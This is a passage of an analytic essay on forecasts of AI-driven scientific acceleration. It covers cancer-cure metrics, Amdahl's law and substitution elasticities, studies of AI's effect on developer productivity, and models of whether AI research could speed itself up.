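Whether ageing counts as a disease is a larger uncertainty. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in its latest classification of diseases, then changed the wording after objections. Amodei's forecast covers drugs against ageing, and he points out that ageing happens over decades. If ageing counts as a disease, nobody could confirm within ten years that a treatment had ended it.

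### An end state for physics

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) predicted rapid progress and expected its eventual triumphs to include "the discovery of all of physics" (Fortune, 2024). In *The Gentle Singularity*, published the following June, Altman (2025) wrote that it was hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. He suggested that they might solve high-energy physics (the study of elementary particles and forces) one year and begin colonising space the next.

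Physicists have no agreed list of problems whose solution would complete their subject. They might want a single theory of all the forces, or an explanation of dark matter, or the ability to predict how any material behaves. Even a complete set of laws would leave much of this work undone, because knowing the laws isn't enough to work out all their consequences.

It would also be hard to know that nothing remained to be discovered. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson said that the main principles of physics seemed to be firmly established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year.

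Altman has also proposed a narrower test. He asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model would count as AGI if it solved quantum gravity and could explain how and why it had done so. Deutsch agreed that it would, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Physicists at least know what the problem is, namely to reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, which describes matter at very small scales.

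"Solved" could mean having a consistent theory or having one that experiments have confirmed. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists detected the particle in 2012. The wait could be longer for quantum gravity, because many of its predicted effects are far too small for present instruments to detect.

### The compressed century as a unit

Amodei's main forecast is 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, with progress measured in years of unaided human research. His wording allows for rates from five to twenty times normal. The rate is ten times normal if 50 years of progress take 5 years or 100 take 10, five times if 50 take 10, and twenty times if 100 take 5.

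Other forecasts also measure change in years of progress, but differ in scope and starting point. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on AI for science, spoke of doing 25 years of science in five. Weil was speaking about all of science, starting in 2026, whereas Amodei's main forecast covers biology and medicine and starts when powerful AI arrives. Weil pointed to a series of mathematical problems that an OpenAI model had helped to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao called these problems the "lowest hanging fruit". There is no accepted way to convert solved problems into years of progress.

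A bigger difficulty is that progress with AI has to be compared with what people would have achieved without it, which nobody will ever observe. Hassabis said in a conversation published by McDowell (2026) that three million researchers use AlphaFold, including almost every biologist. Even the current rate of progress therefore no longer measures what people can do without AI.

Amodei suggests estimating the rate of progress without AI from the achievements of the 20th century or the first two decades of the 21st. The estimate then depends on how the forecaster extends the trend. AI for Less Suffering quotes his argument that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so another near-doubling, to 150, would be "on trend". But adding another 35 years, the same gain as in the 20th century, gives a baseline of 110, which is 40 years lower.

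A forecaster can replace the imaginary century with things that people count, although each can mislead.

One possible measure is the number of approved drugs with new mechanisms, which act on the body in a way no earlier drug did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 20 such drugs in 2022 and 20 in 2023, while its total of new drugs rose from 37 to 55. A tenfold increase would mean about 200 a year. But a drug that adds a few weeks of life counts as much as one that ends a disease, and the count would miss much of the progress against childhood leukaemia, because that progress came from better use of existing drugs. Approvals also come years after discoveries, so a low count in the first few years would not show that discovery was slow.

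Life expectancy covers more of what people care about. Demographers calculate it from the death rates of a single year, so it can fall during an epidemic even while medicine improves. In the United States it fell by more than two years between 2019 and 2021. Much of its 20th-century rise came from a drop in deaths among infants and children, and rich countries have few such deaths left to prevent. Even a complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, since the people it saved would later die of something else.

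Age-adjusted mortality, the death rate a population would have if its mix of ages stayed the same, works better for a single disease. Without the adjustment, the cancer death rate could rise just because more people were living to 80. The adjusted American cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, but much of the decline came from people smoking less. The measure also misses treatments that relieve suffering without preventing many deaths. If Amodei is right that AI could help cure most mental illness within a decade, death rates would show only a small part of the benefit.

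The compressed century conveys how large a change Amodei expects, but it can't show whether he was right. The counts can at least be compared with thresholds set in advance.

### Rewriting "AI cures cancer by 2035"

The forecast "AI cures cancer by 2035" could mean any of the statements below. The thresholds are illustrative, and each statement uses American data because the records are public and consistent.

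| | Drug approvals | Survival | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of AI-designed cancer drugs with full FDA approval | Five-year survival of Americans diagnosed with pancreatic cancer in 2030, adjusted for deaths from other causes | Age-adjusted US death rate from all cancers |
| Threshold | At least 10 | At least 50%, up from about 13% | At most 71 per 100,000, half the 2023 rate of about 142 |
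| Date | 31 December 2035 | End of 2035, judged when the figures appear | Calendar year 2035, judged when the figures appear |
| Source | The FDA's public database of approved drugs | The National Cancer Institute's cancer registries | The official death statistics of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention |
| Rule for crediting AI | A patent or peer-reviewed paper published before approval states that an AI system proposed the molecule | The main US treatment guidelines for 2030 list a drug that meets the approvals rule as a preferred treatment | Most of a five-member panel, named in advance, attributes at least half the fall since 2023 to AI-designed drugs or AI-read scans |

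The approvals version is the easiest to judge but the least connected to a cure. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months. Ten more such drugs would meet the threshold but barely change the death rate.

The survival version measures something patients care about, but earlier diagnosis can distort it. Suppose a woman learns at 67 that she has pancreatic cancer and dies at 69. If a better scan had found the tumour at 63 and she had still died at 69, she would have counted as a five-year survivor without living any longer. The date is also more demanding than it looks, because a drug that doctors began to use in 2033 would come too late for most people diagnosed in 2030.

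The version based on deaths avoids the problem with early diagnosis because it counts how many people die. If the death rate kept falling by 1.5% a year, it would be about 118 per 100,000 in 2035, so a fall to 71 would be a clear break from the trend. It would be hard to tell whether AI caused that fall, since fewer smokers, cheaper screening and drugs designed by people would also lower the rate, so this version, unlike the others, needs a panel.

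The rewriting loses a good deal. Nine approvals would count as failure and ten as success, although the difference to patients might be tiny. A cure discovered in 2034 and still in trials a year later would fail all three tests, so tracking scientific discovery would require a separate statement about laboratory results. A treatment used only in China would not count either. Many people take the original promise to mean that a cancer diagnosis would no longer be frightening, and none of the versions measures that.

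The rules for crediting AI also exclude a drug if an AI system identified the protein to target but a chemist designed the molecule. A looser rule that accepted any help from AI might count every new drug by 2035, even those for which AI only drafted the paperwork. Neither rule establishes whether people would have found the same drug without AI, or how much later.

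## Estimating the speed-up when AI does part of the work

To predict how much sooner AI will bring a cure, a forecaster first has to estimate how much faster the research will go. If AI finishes in a minute an analysis that used to take a researcher a day, the whole project speeds up by far less, because much of its time is spent on steps that AI doesn't speed up.

### Amdahl's law for a research project

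In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a calculation that the processors can share, so the rest limits the total gain. The same arithmetic applies to any project whose steps follow one another.

Suppose a project takes 120 months. Researchers spend 96 of them reading, planning, writing code and analysing data, and the other 24 waiting for cells to grow or animals to age. If AI does the first kind of work 100 times faster, the 96 months shrink to about one, but the 24 months of waiting remain. The project now takes about 25 months, so it runs 4.8 times faster.

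In general, let p be the share of the project's serial time that AI speeds up, and let s be the number of times faster that part becomes. The new duration, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − p) + p/s. The speed-up is the inverse of that:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.8 and s is 100, so the speed-up is 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or 4.8. As s rises, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which here is 5. An AI a million times faster than people would save less than one more month. A tenfold speed-up requires p to be at least 0.9, however fast the AI is. If the AI is only ten times faster than people, it has to speed up every step to achieve a tenfold speed-up overall.

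Only time on the longest chain of dependent steps counts toward p, so p can differ from the share of the work that AI does. For example, if a technician does three weeks of paperwork while the cultures grow, an AI that finishes the paperwork in a minute does not bring the result forward. Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of its research and development therefore doesn't imply that p is 0.9 there.

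AI can also add steps. If people need to check its output, and the checking takes a tenth as long as the original project, the speed-up in the example falls from 4.8 to 3.2. But AI might also remove some of the waiting. If better predictions let the researchers skip half their experiments, the 24 months of waiting become 12 and the project runs 9.3 times faster, a far larger gain than they would get from making the AI a million times faster.

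### Weak links and substitution

Amdahl's law treats the steps as fixed, but people can often rearrange their work when one input becomes cheap. A restaurant that runs short of pasta can serve more rice, but a bicycle factory that runs short of wheels gains nothing from extra frames. Economists measure how readily producers swap one input for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which they change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price changes by one per cent. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like frames and wheels. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, like rice and pasta.

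Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give a formula for what happens to output when one input becomes s times more plentiful and the others stay the same. With the letters used above, it is:

gain in output = (p × s^k + 1 − p)^(1/k), where k = (σ − 1)/σ

p measures how heavily output depends on the plentiful input. If 1% more of that input raises output by 0.8%, p is 0.8. When σ is 1/2, k is −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but the gain approaches s^p as σ approaches 1. The table varies σ while holding p at 0.8 and s at 100.

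| σ | Relation between the inputs | Gain in output | Limit as s grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions, like frames and wheels | 1 (no gain) | 1 |
| 1/4 | Strong complements | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1/2 | Complements, as in Amdahl's law | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1 | The dividing line | 40 | None |
| Unlimited | Perfect substitutes | 80 | None |

The same AI could therefore raise output by 70% or fortyfold, depending on how well abundant AI thinking makes up for scarce experiments, equipment or human attention. Forecasters who expect equally capable AI may still disagree about its effects.

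In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks σ is low. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than they did in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps weak links. One of his examples is the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 even though most of the other parts worked.

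The argument builds on earlier work by Jones with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Jones (2025) says they treated AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, after textile looms, steam engines and computers. The consequence, as Demirer and colleagues explain, is that even complete automation of some tasks produces only a finite gain if the tasks done by machines and those done by people are complements.

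Jones calculates that an infinite amount of software would make the economy only about 2% richer. In his formula, fully automating a set of tasks multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − share), where the share is the fraction of total spending that goes to those tasks. Software's share is about 2%, so the limit is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Demirer and colleagues show that this limit assumes a σ of 1/2. With a σ of 1/4 the gain would be only 0.7%, and with a σ of 1 or more there would be no limit. The calculation also leaves out any help that unlimited software would give in automating the other 98% of the economy, where people who predict large effects expect most of the gain.

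*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses historical data on American industries to estimate how fast future automation would raise growth, and finds a σ well below 1. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), output would be only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than without the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also predicts modest effects on growth over the next decade or two, while accepting that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly.

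Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and extends a historical trend in which the last tasks take a very long time to automate. In Jones's fastest scenario, economic growth rises to 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30% by then. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to their views on weak links.

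The historical trend is good evidence only if AI automates tasks roughly as earlier machines did. A loom could only weave, so engineers had to invent a separate machine for almost every other task that limited output. A sufficiently general AI could take over many of the remaining office tasks within a few years. It would still need robots for physical tasks, and those may take longer to build.

### Amodei's case for a tenfold gain in biology

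Amodei approaches the same problem by considering the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. In his example, an air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He lists several things that could limit research in the same way, including the speed of experiments, the supply of data and legal limits on researchers. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, so he doubts that being much cleverer would help them much.

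In biology, however, he thinks clever researchers are the scarce input. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress. His examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes.

Amodei gives several reasons for thinking that more talent could multiply the rate of such discoveries by ten or more. A few researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects were small, or seemed unpromising at first, so lack of money was probably not the main obstacle. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. He also thinks most of them don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

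This evidence is suggestive, but each part has another explanation. Scientists who make one important discovery find it easier to get money, equipment and good students, which helps them make the next. Once someone has made a discovery, it is also easier to see that the discovery was possible.

CRISPR, Amodei's main example of a late discovery, supports him less well than he suggests. He writes that scientists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But researchers in Osaka reported only an unexplained repeating pattern in bacterial DNA in 1987. Experiments did not confirm its role in immunity until 2007, and in 2012 biologists showed that they could program the system to cut DNA at a place of their choice. A cleverer researcher might have guessed the pattern's purpose much sooner, but someone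 would still have had to do the experiments.

Amodei's tenfold estimate depends heavily on how fast the rest of biology moves. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress, and AI makes them ten times as frequent while everything else continues at its present rate. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. If every advance needs both halves, progress becomes only about 1.8 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Amodei reaches ten because he believes everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

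Amdahl's law also limits how much waiting Amodei's forecast can allow where discoveries depend on one another. To fit 50 years of progress into 10, waiting can take up at most a fifth of the time in the longest chain of dependent discoveries, and to fit in 100 years, at most a tenth. Fitting a century of progress into one year would leave room for only one year of waiting, which a few animal experiments in a row would use up. This is why Amodei doubts that progress could speed up a hundredfold.

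The limit applies to each chain separately, so it matters whether discoveries are independent. If AI halved the time each project took and laboratories ran five times as many projects at once, discoveries would arrive ten times as often, although each project would be only twice as fast. Amodei could therefore be right about the rate of discovery even if a patient waiting for a particular treatment benefited much less.

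Running more projects also requires more incubators, mice and technicians, which extra copies of an AI model don't provide. Ten times as many discoveries a year would need about ten times as many experiments, unless AI chose the experiments better or replaced some of them with calculations. Later discoveries may also be harder than earlier ones. Jones argues that ideas are getting harder to find, so countries have to put ever more resources into research to keep economic growth constant.

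A different objection is that Amodei's forecast is too cautious. He seems to imagine 5 to 10 years in which AI remains only somewhat better than the best people, even though it could be helping to build much better AI during that time. He replies that AI probably will help in this way, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because more intelligence helps less once other things are in short supply.

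Amdahl's law supports his reply as long as the slow steps stay the same. If p is 0.8, making AI 100 times faster than people instead of 10 times raises the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Raising it further to 10,000 times adds only another 0.2.

But a better AI might also shorten the slow steps. If it found a way to learn from cells in a week what now takes a year in mice, the limit on the speed-up would rise. Amodei accepts that intelligence will increasingly find ways around the other constraints, so he can't treat them as fixed when he answers this objection. People can still disagree about how quickly AI could shorten or replace experiments, and neither formula can settle that.

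### What happened when software developers adopted AI

Software development is a good place to check these estimates because developers use AI heavily and keep records of each stage of their work. Unlike biologists, they rarely have to wait for cells or organisms to grow, so gains from AI should carry over to finished products more easily.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

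The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could have caused some of that increase. The researchers therefore measured how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same.

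He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Developers' output rose about 12% when they started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

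The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, the company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI. Average monthly spending per developer on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. The gain was also much smaller in older parts of the code, about 12% compared with 44% in newer ones. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

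Demirer and colleagues followed the process further, from the first line of code to the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They paired each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people would have been using AI in ways that the data didn't show. They measured the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

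In the study, tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The table gives the combined effect of all the tools at each stage.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with before adoption |
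|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Counting lines of code exaggerates the gain because AI tends to write longer code than people do. The estimate for releases, at the other end of the table, is uncertain because most of the developers had published none in the weeks before adoption and had to be left out. It also excludes any effect from agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases.

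Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That could account for some of the 180%, but not most of it.

People may not use a product after its release. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications on four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose on most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase on any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

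### Where the gain was lost

At the company that He and colleagues studied, review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to a final decision.

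On GitHub, the gain in code written was much larger than the gain in projects started or released. If commits are a fair measure of how fast developers write code, and writing code takes about 36% of the time needed for a release, then by Amdahl's law a 2.8-fold gain in commits would lead to a 1.3-fold gain in releases. This estimate is rough because Demirer and colleagues measured output, not time.

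Their own model gives a σ of about 1/4 between the work that reaches each stage and the human effort needed there, which makes the two much stronger complements than Amdahl's law assumes. If a stage depended equally on incoming code and human effort, unlimited code would raise its output by only 26%, whereas Amdahl's law would allow it to double. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to research, where AI can propose many designs but people still have to judge which to pursue. They caution that their software figures may not carry over to other fields.

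The two studies differ on why the gains grow. The study by He and colleagues found that developers gain more as they use AI more, but the researchers can't separate the effect of greater use from that of better models. When they tested an invented model release in a month without a real one, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the growth to better models. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain held steady for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. There was no such rise among developers who used code completion in 2022, when the model behind it did not change. Further gains could come quickly if better models are the main cause, but each organisation will need time to learn if practice matters more.

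### Automating the next bottleneck

The company in He and colleagues' study had AI review more of its code instead of waiting for its human reviewers to catch up. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Careful human review never returned to its earlier speed, so the company kept up by sending fewer changes through it.

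Automating a second step can help more than automating the first. Suppose a project spends 50% of its time on writing code, 30% on review and 20% on deciding what to build. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole project runs 1.8 times faster. If AI then does the same for review, the speed-up rises to 3.6, and if it also does so for the decisions, the speed-up reaches 10. A forecaster who saw only the first stage and extended the trend would badly underestimate the later gains, but one who assumed that the last step will be as easy to automate as the first would risk overestimating them.

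Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but their existing machines had improved as fast as they really did. They found that nearly all the growth in business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. This suggests that most of the benefit came from automating more tasks, because improving machines that already did their part well didn't speed up the slower tasks that limited output.

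Automating a slow step removes a bottleneck only if the automated version does the same job. At the software company, the share of changes that developers reversed held steady or fell slightly after the shift to automated review, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues could not measure service failures or how hard the code would be to maintain, and such problems may take years to appear. The company could also choose how much human review to cut, whereas a biologist waiting for a tumour to grow in a mouse can go faster only by finding another experiment that answers the same question.

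## Testing whether AI research speeds itself up

Researchers at an AI company use the models they are trying to improve, so each better model can help them build the next one sooner. Developers at an ordinary software company may write more code with an AI tool, but their work doesn't improve the tool. If the feedback loop at AI companies is strong enough, AI that can run a whole research programme may arrive years earlier than past trends suggest. Otherwise, progress will still depend mainly on how fast companies can add researchers and chips.

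### The loop since 1965

The British statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes Good in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks hundreds of millions of AI systems could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

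People are still part of the loop today. A researcher asks a model to write the code for an experiment on training methods. If the experiment reveals a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the company's algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The company can use the saving to train a more capable model, which will help with the next experiments. This kind of progress has been fast for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between the model's release in 2019 and 2026.

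Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues think Good was wrong to treat the explosion as certain. The difficulty of making discoveries may grow faster than AI's ability to make them, or researchers may run short of something else they need, such as chips. A company could therefore automate all its research and still see progress slow. Cunningham and his colleagues ask instead whether AI progress could reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning it would keep speeding up even if the company added no more people, chips or other outside inputs.

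### When progress fades, holds or accelerates

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the amount of research effort. The yearly gain in efficiency is proportional to:

E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponents come from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. λ (lambda) is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to effort. If 1% more researchers make only 0.7% more discoveries, because some of them duplicate each other's work, λ is 0.7. β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Dividing by A turns the yearly gain into a growth rate:

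growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β (times a constant)

If β is above zero, a team of fixed size makes slower and slower proportional progress. To keep the growth rate steady as efficiency rises by 1%, the company has to increase its research effort by β/λ per cent. In the long run, each extra 1% of effort therefore raises efficiency by λ/β per cent, and this ratio is the return to research effort, r.

The equation changes once AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). As A rises, the growth rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1.

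Suppose software improves by 1%, which gives the company 1% more research effort. If r is 0.8, that effort improves the software by only another 0.8%, then 0.64%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If r is 1.4, the next gains are 1.4% and almost 2%, and they keep growing.

The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take after full automation if the first took 4.5 months and β were about 1.

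| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | Total for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 13.6 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | about 2 weeks | 17 months |

When r is 0.8, software still improves, but more slowly each year. After six years, it would be about 500 times as efficient.

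### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the research, so a 1% improvement in software does not yet add 1% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three links, multiply the strengths of the links and check whether the product exceeds 1.

Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the numbers of researchers and chips. Each 1% of extra research effort has therefore produced about 1% more efficiency, which means the link from effort to better algorithms has a strength of about 1.

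Cunningham and colleagues measure the effect of better algorithms using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. They estimate this effect at 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. They get this figure from the effect of extra computing power, assuming that better algorithms and more computing power improve a model in the same way.

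The remaining link is the increase in research effort that each extra ECI point brings, and hardly any data exist on it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how large it would have to be:

1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1, so the gain per point must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

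They then roughly estimate the real gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff reported in a company survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at about 9% a point (ln(4)/16), well short of 15%.

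Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. One reason is that it describes people's own tasks, but research also depends on experiments that people cannot speed up just by working faster. Another is that people judge their own productivity badly. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, imprecise questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

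Experiments and other surveys also suggest smaller gains. In a trial with experienced programmers in early 2025, METR found that AI made tasks take 19% longer. In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with some of the same programmers, in which tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The true gain could be larger, because the trial missed some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most from AI. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring, the median worker reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them three times as fast.

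Anthropic has also reported that each of its engineers merges about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. METR (2026) calculated that this would raise the productivity of a researcher who used to spend half their time coding by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9. This estimate could be too low if AI also helps with the other half of the job, or too high if AI writes longer code than people do.

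The table shows how each of these figures would affect the loop.

| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Further gain in efficiency from an initial 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range for value) | 4.3% | 0.28% |
| 2.8 times (from Anthropic's lines of code) | 6.4% | 0.42% |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff survey) | 8.7% | 0.56% |
| 11.7 times (the threshold) | 15.4% | 1% |

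A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If a 1% gain leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, the gains total about 2.3%. Progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help if the company kept adding people and chips at its usual rate, but it would gradually slow if the company stopped adding them.

The threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when every part of model development is counted. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% a point, so a gain of 9% would already exceed it. But research inputs may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown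 a hundredfold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return and raise the threshold.

Naam is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be less than twice as strong, though they assume a productivity gain that they consider too high. Nobody outside the companies has the data to choose between these estimates with much confidence.

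### Why the gain per point may rise

The 9% is an average over about a year and a half, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues observe that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. This makes sense because a model that fails at almost every research task is of little use even after it improves, while one that nearly succeeds at a task may need only a small improvement to take it over.

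There is some evidence that models are also getting better at choosing what to do next in a project. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025.

Another METR experiment suggests that the gain might not keep rising. METR had AI agents try to make a small language model train faster, a problem on which programmers compete in public. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People cost more at the start, roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then run out of ideas, so paying for more of their time would not have replaced the people.

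Improvements may also come in spurts. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing power for training, Amdahl's law limits the efficiency gain to a factor of two. Progress might accelerate for a while and then slow down until AI could improve the other process too.

### What full automation would change

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan, who studies AI governance, and 21 colleagues consider what would happen after AI took over all AI research. The colleagues include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group calculates that if AI systems could do expert research at today's running costs, one leading company would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

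The estimates used for the return to research effort (r) come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which are above 1, so progress would accelerate in all three areas. But the uncertainty is large. The 90% credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last is entirely above 1.

Averaging the central estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, or an r of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and calculate that after about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

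This result depends on the starting speed as well as on r. If efficiency tripled each year at first, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same calculation would give about 29 months. The result also assumes that software can become about 370 times as efficient, which is the gain needed before progress is ten times as fast. On the GPT-2 measure, a gain of that size took more than six years. If r were 1.2 and β were 1, the required gain would be 100,000-fold. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

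The historical data behind r are also crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which counts a doctoral student the same as a leading researcher. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them could raise r.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could weaken the loop, including diminishing returns, which r already measures, and a shortage of computing power or data. They expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own graded attempts instead, but grading an attempt in biology may require slow, expensive experiments.

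Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much AI research can speed itself up, just as weak links limit the rest of the economy. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough overcomes this limit, but they have no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

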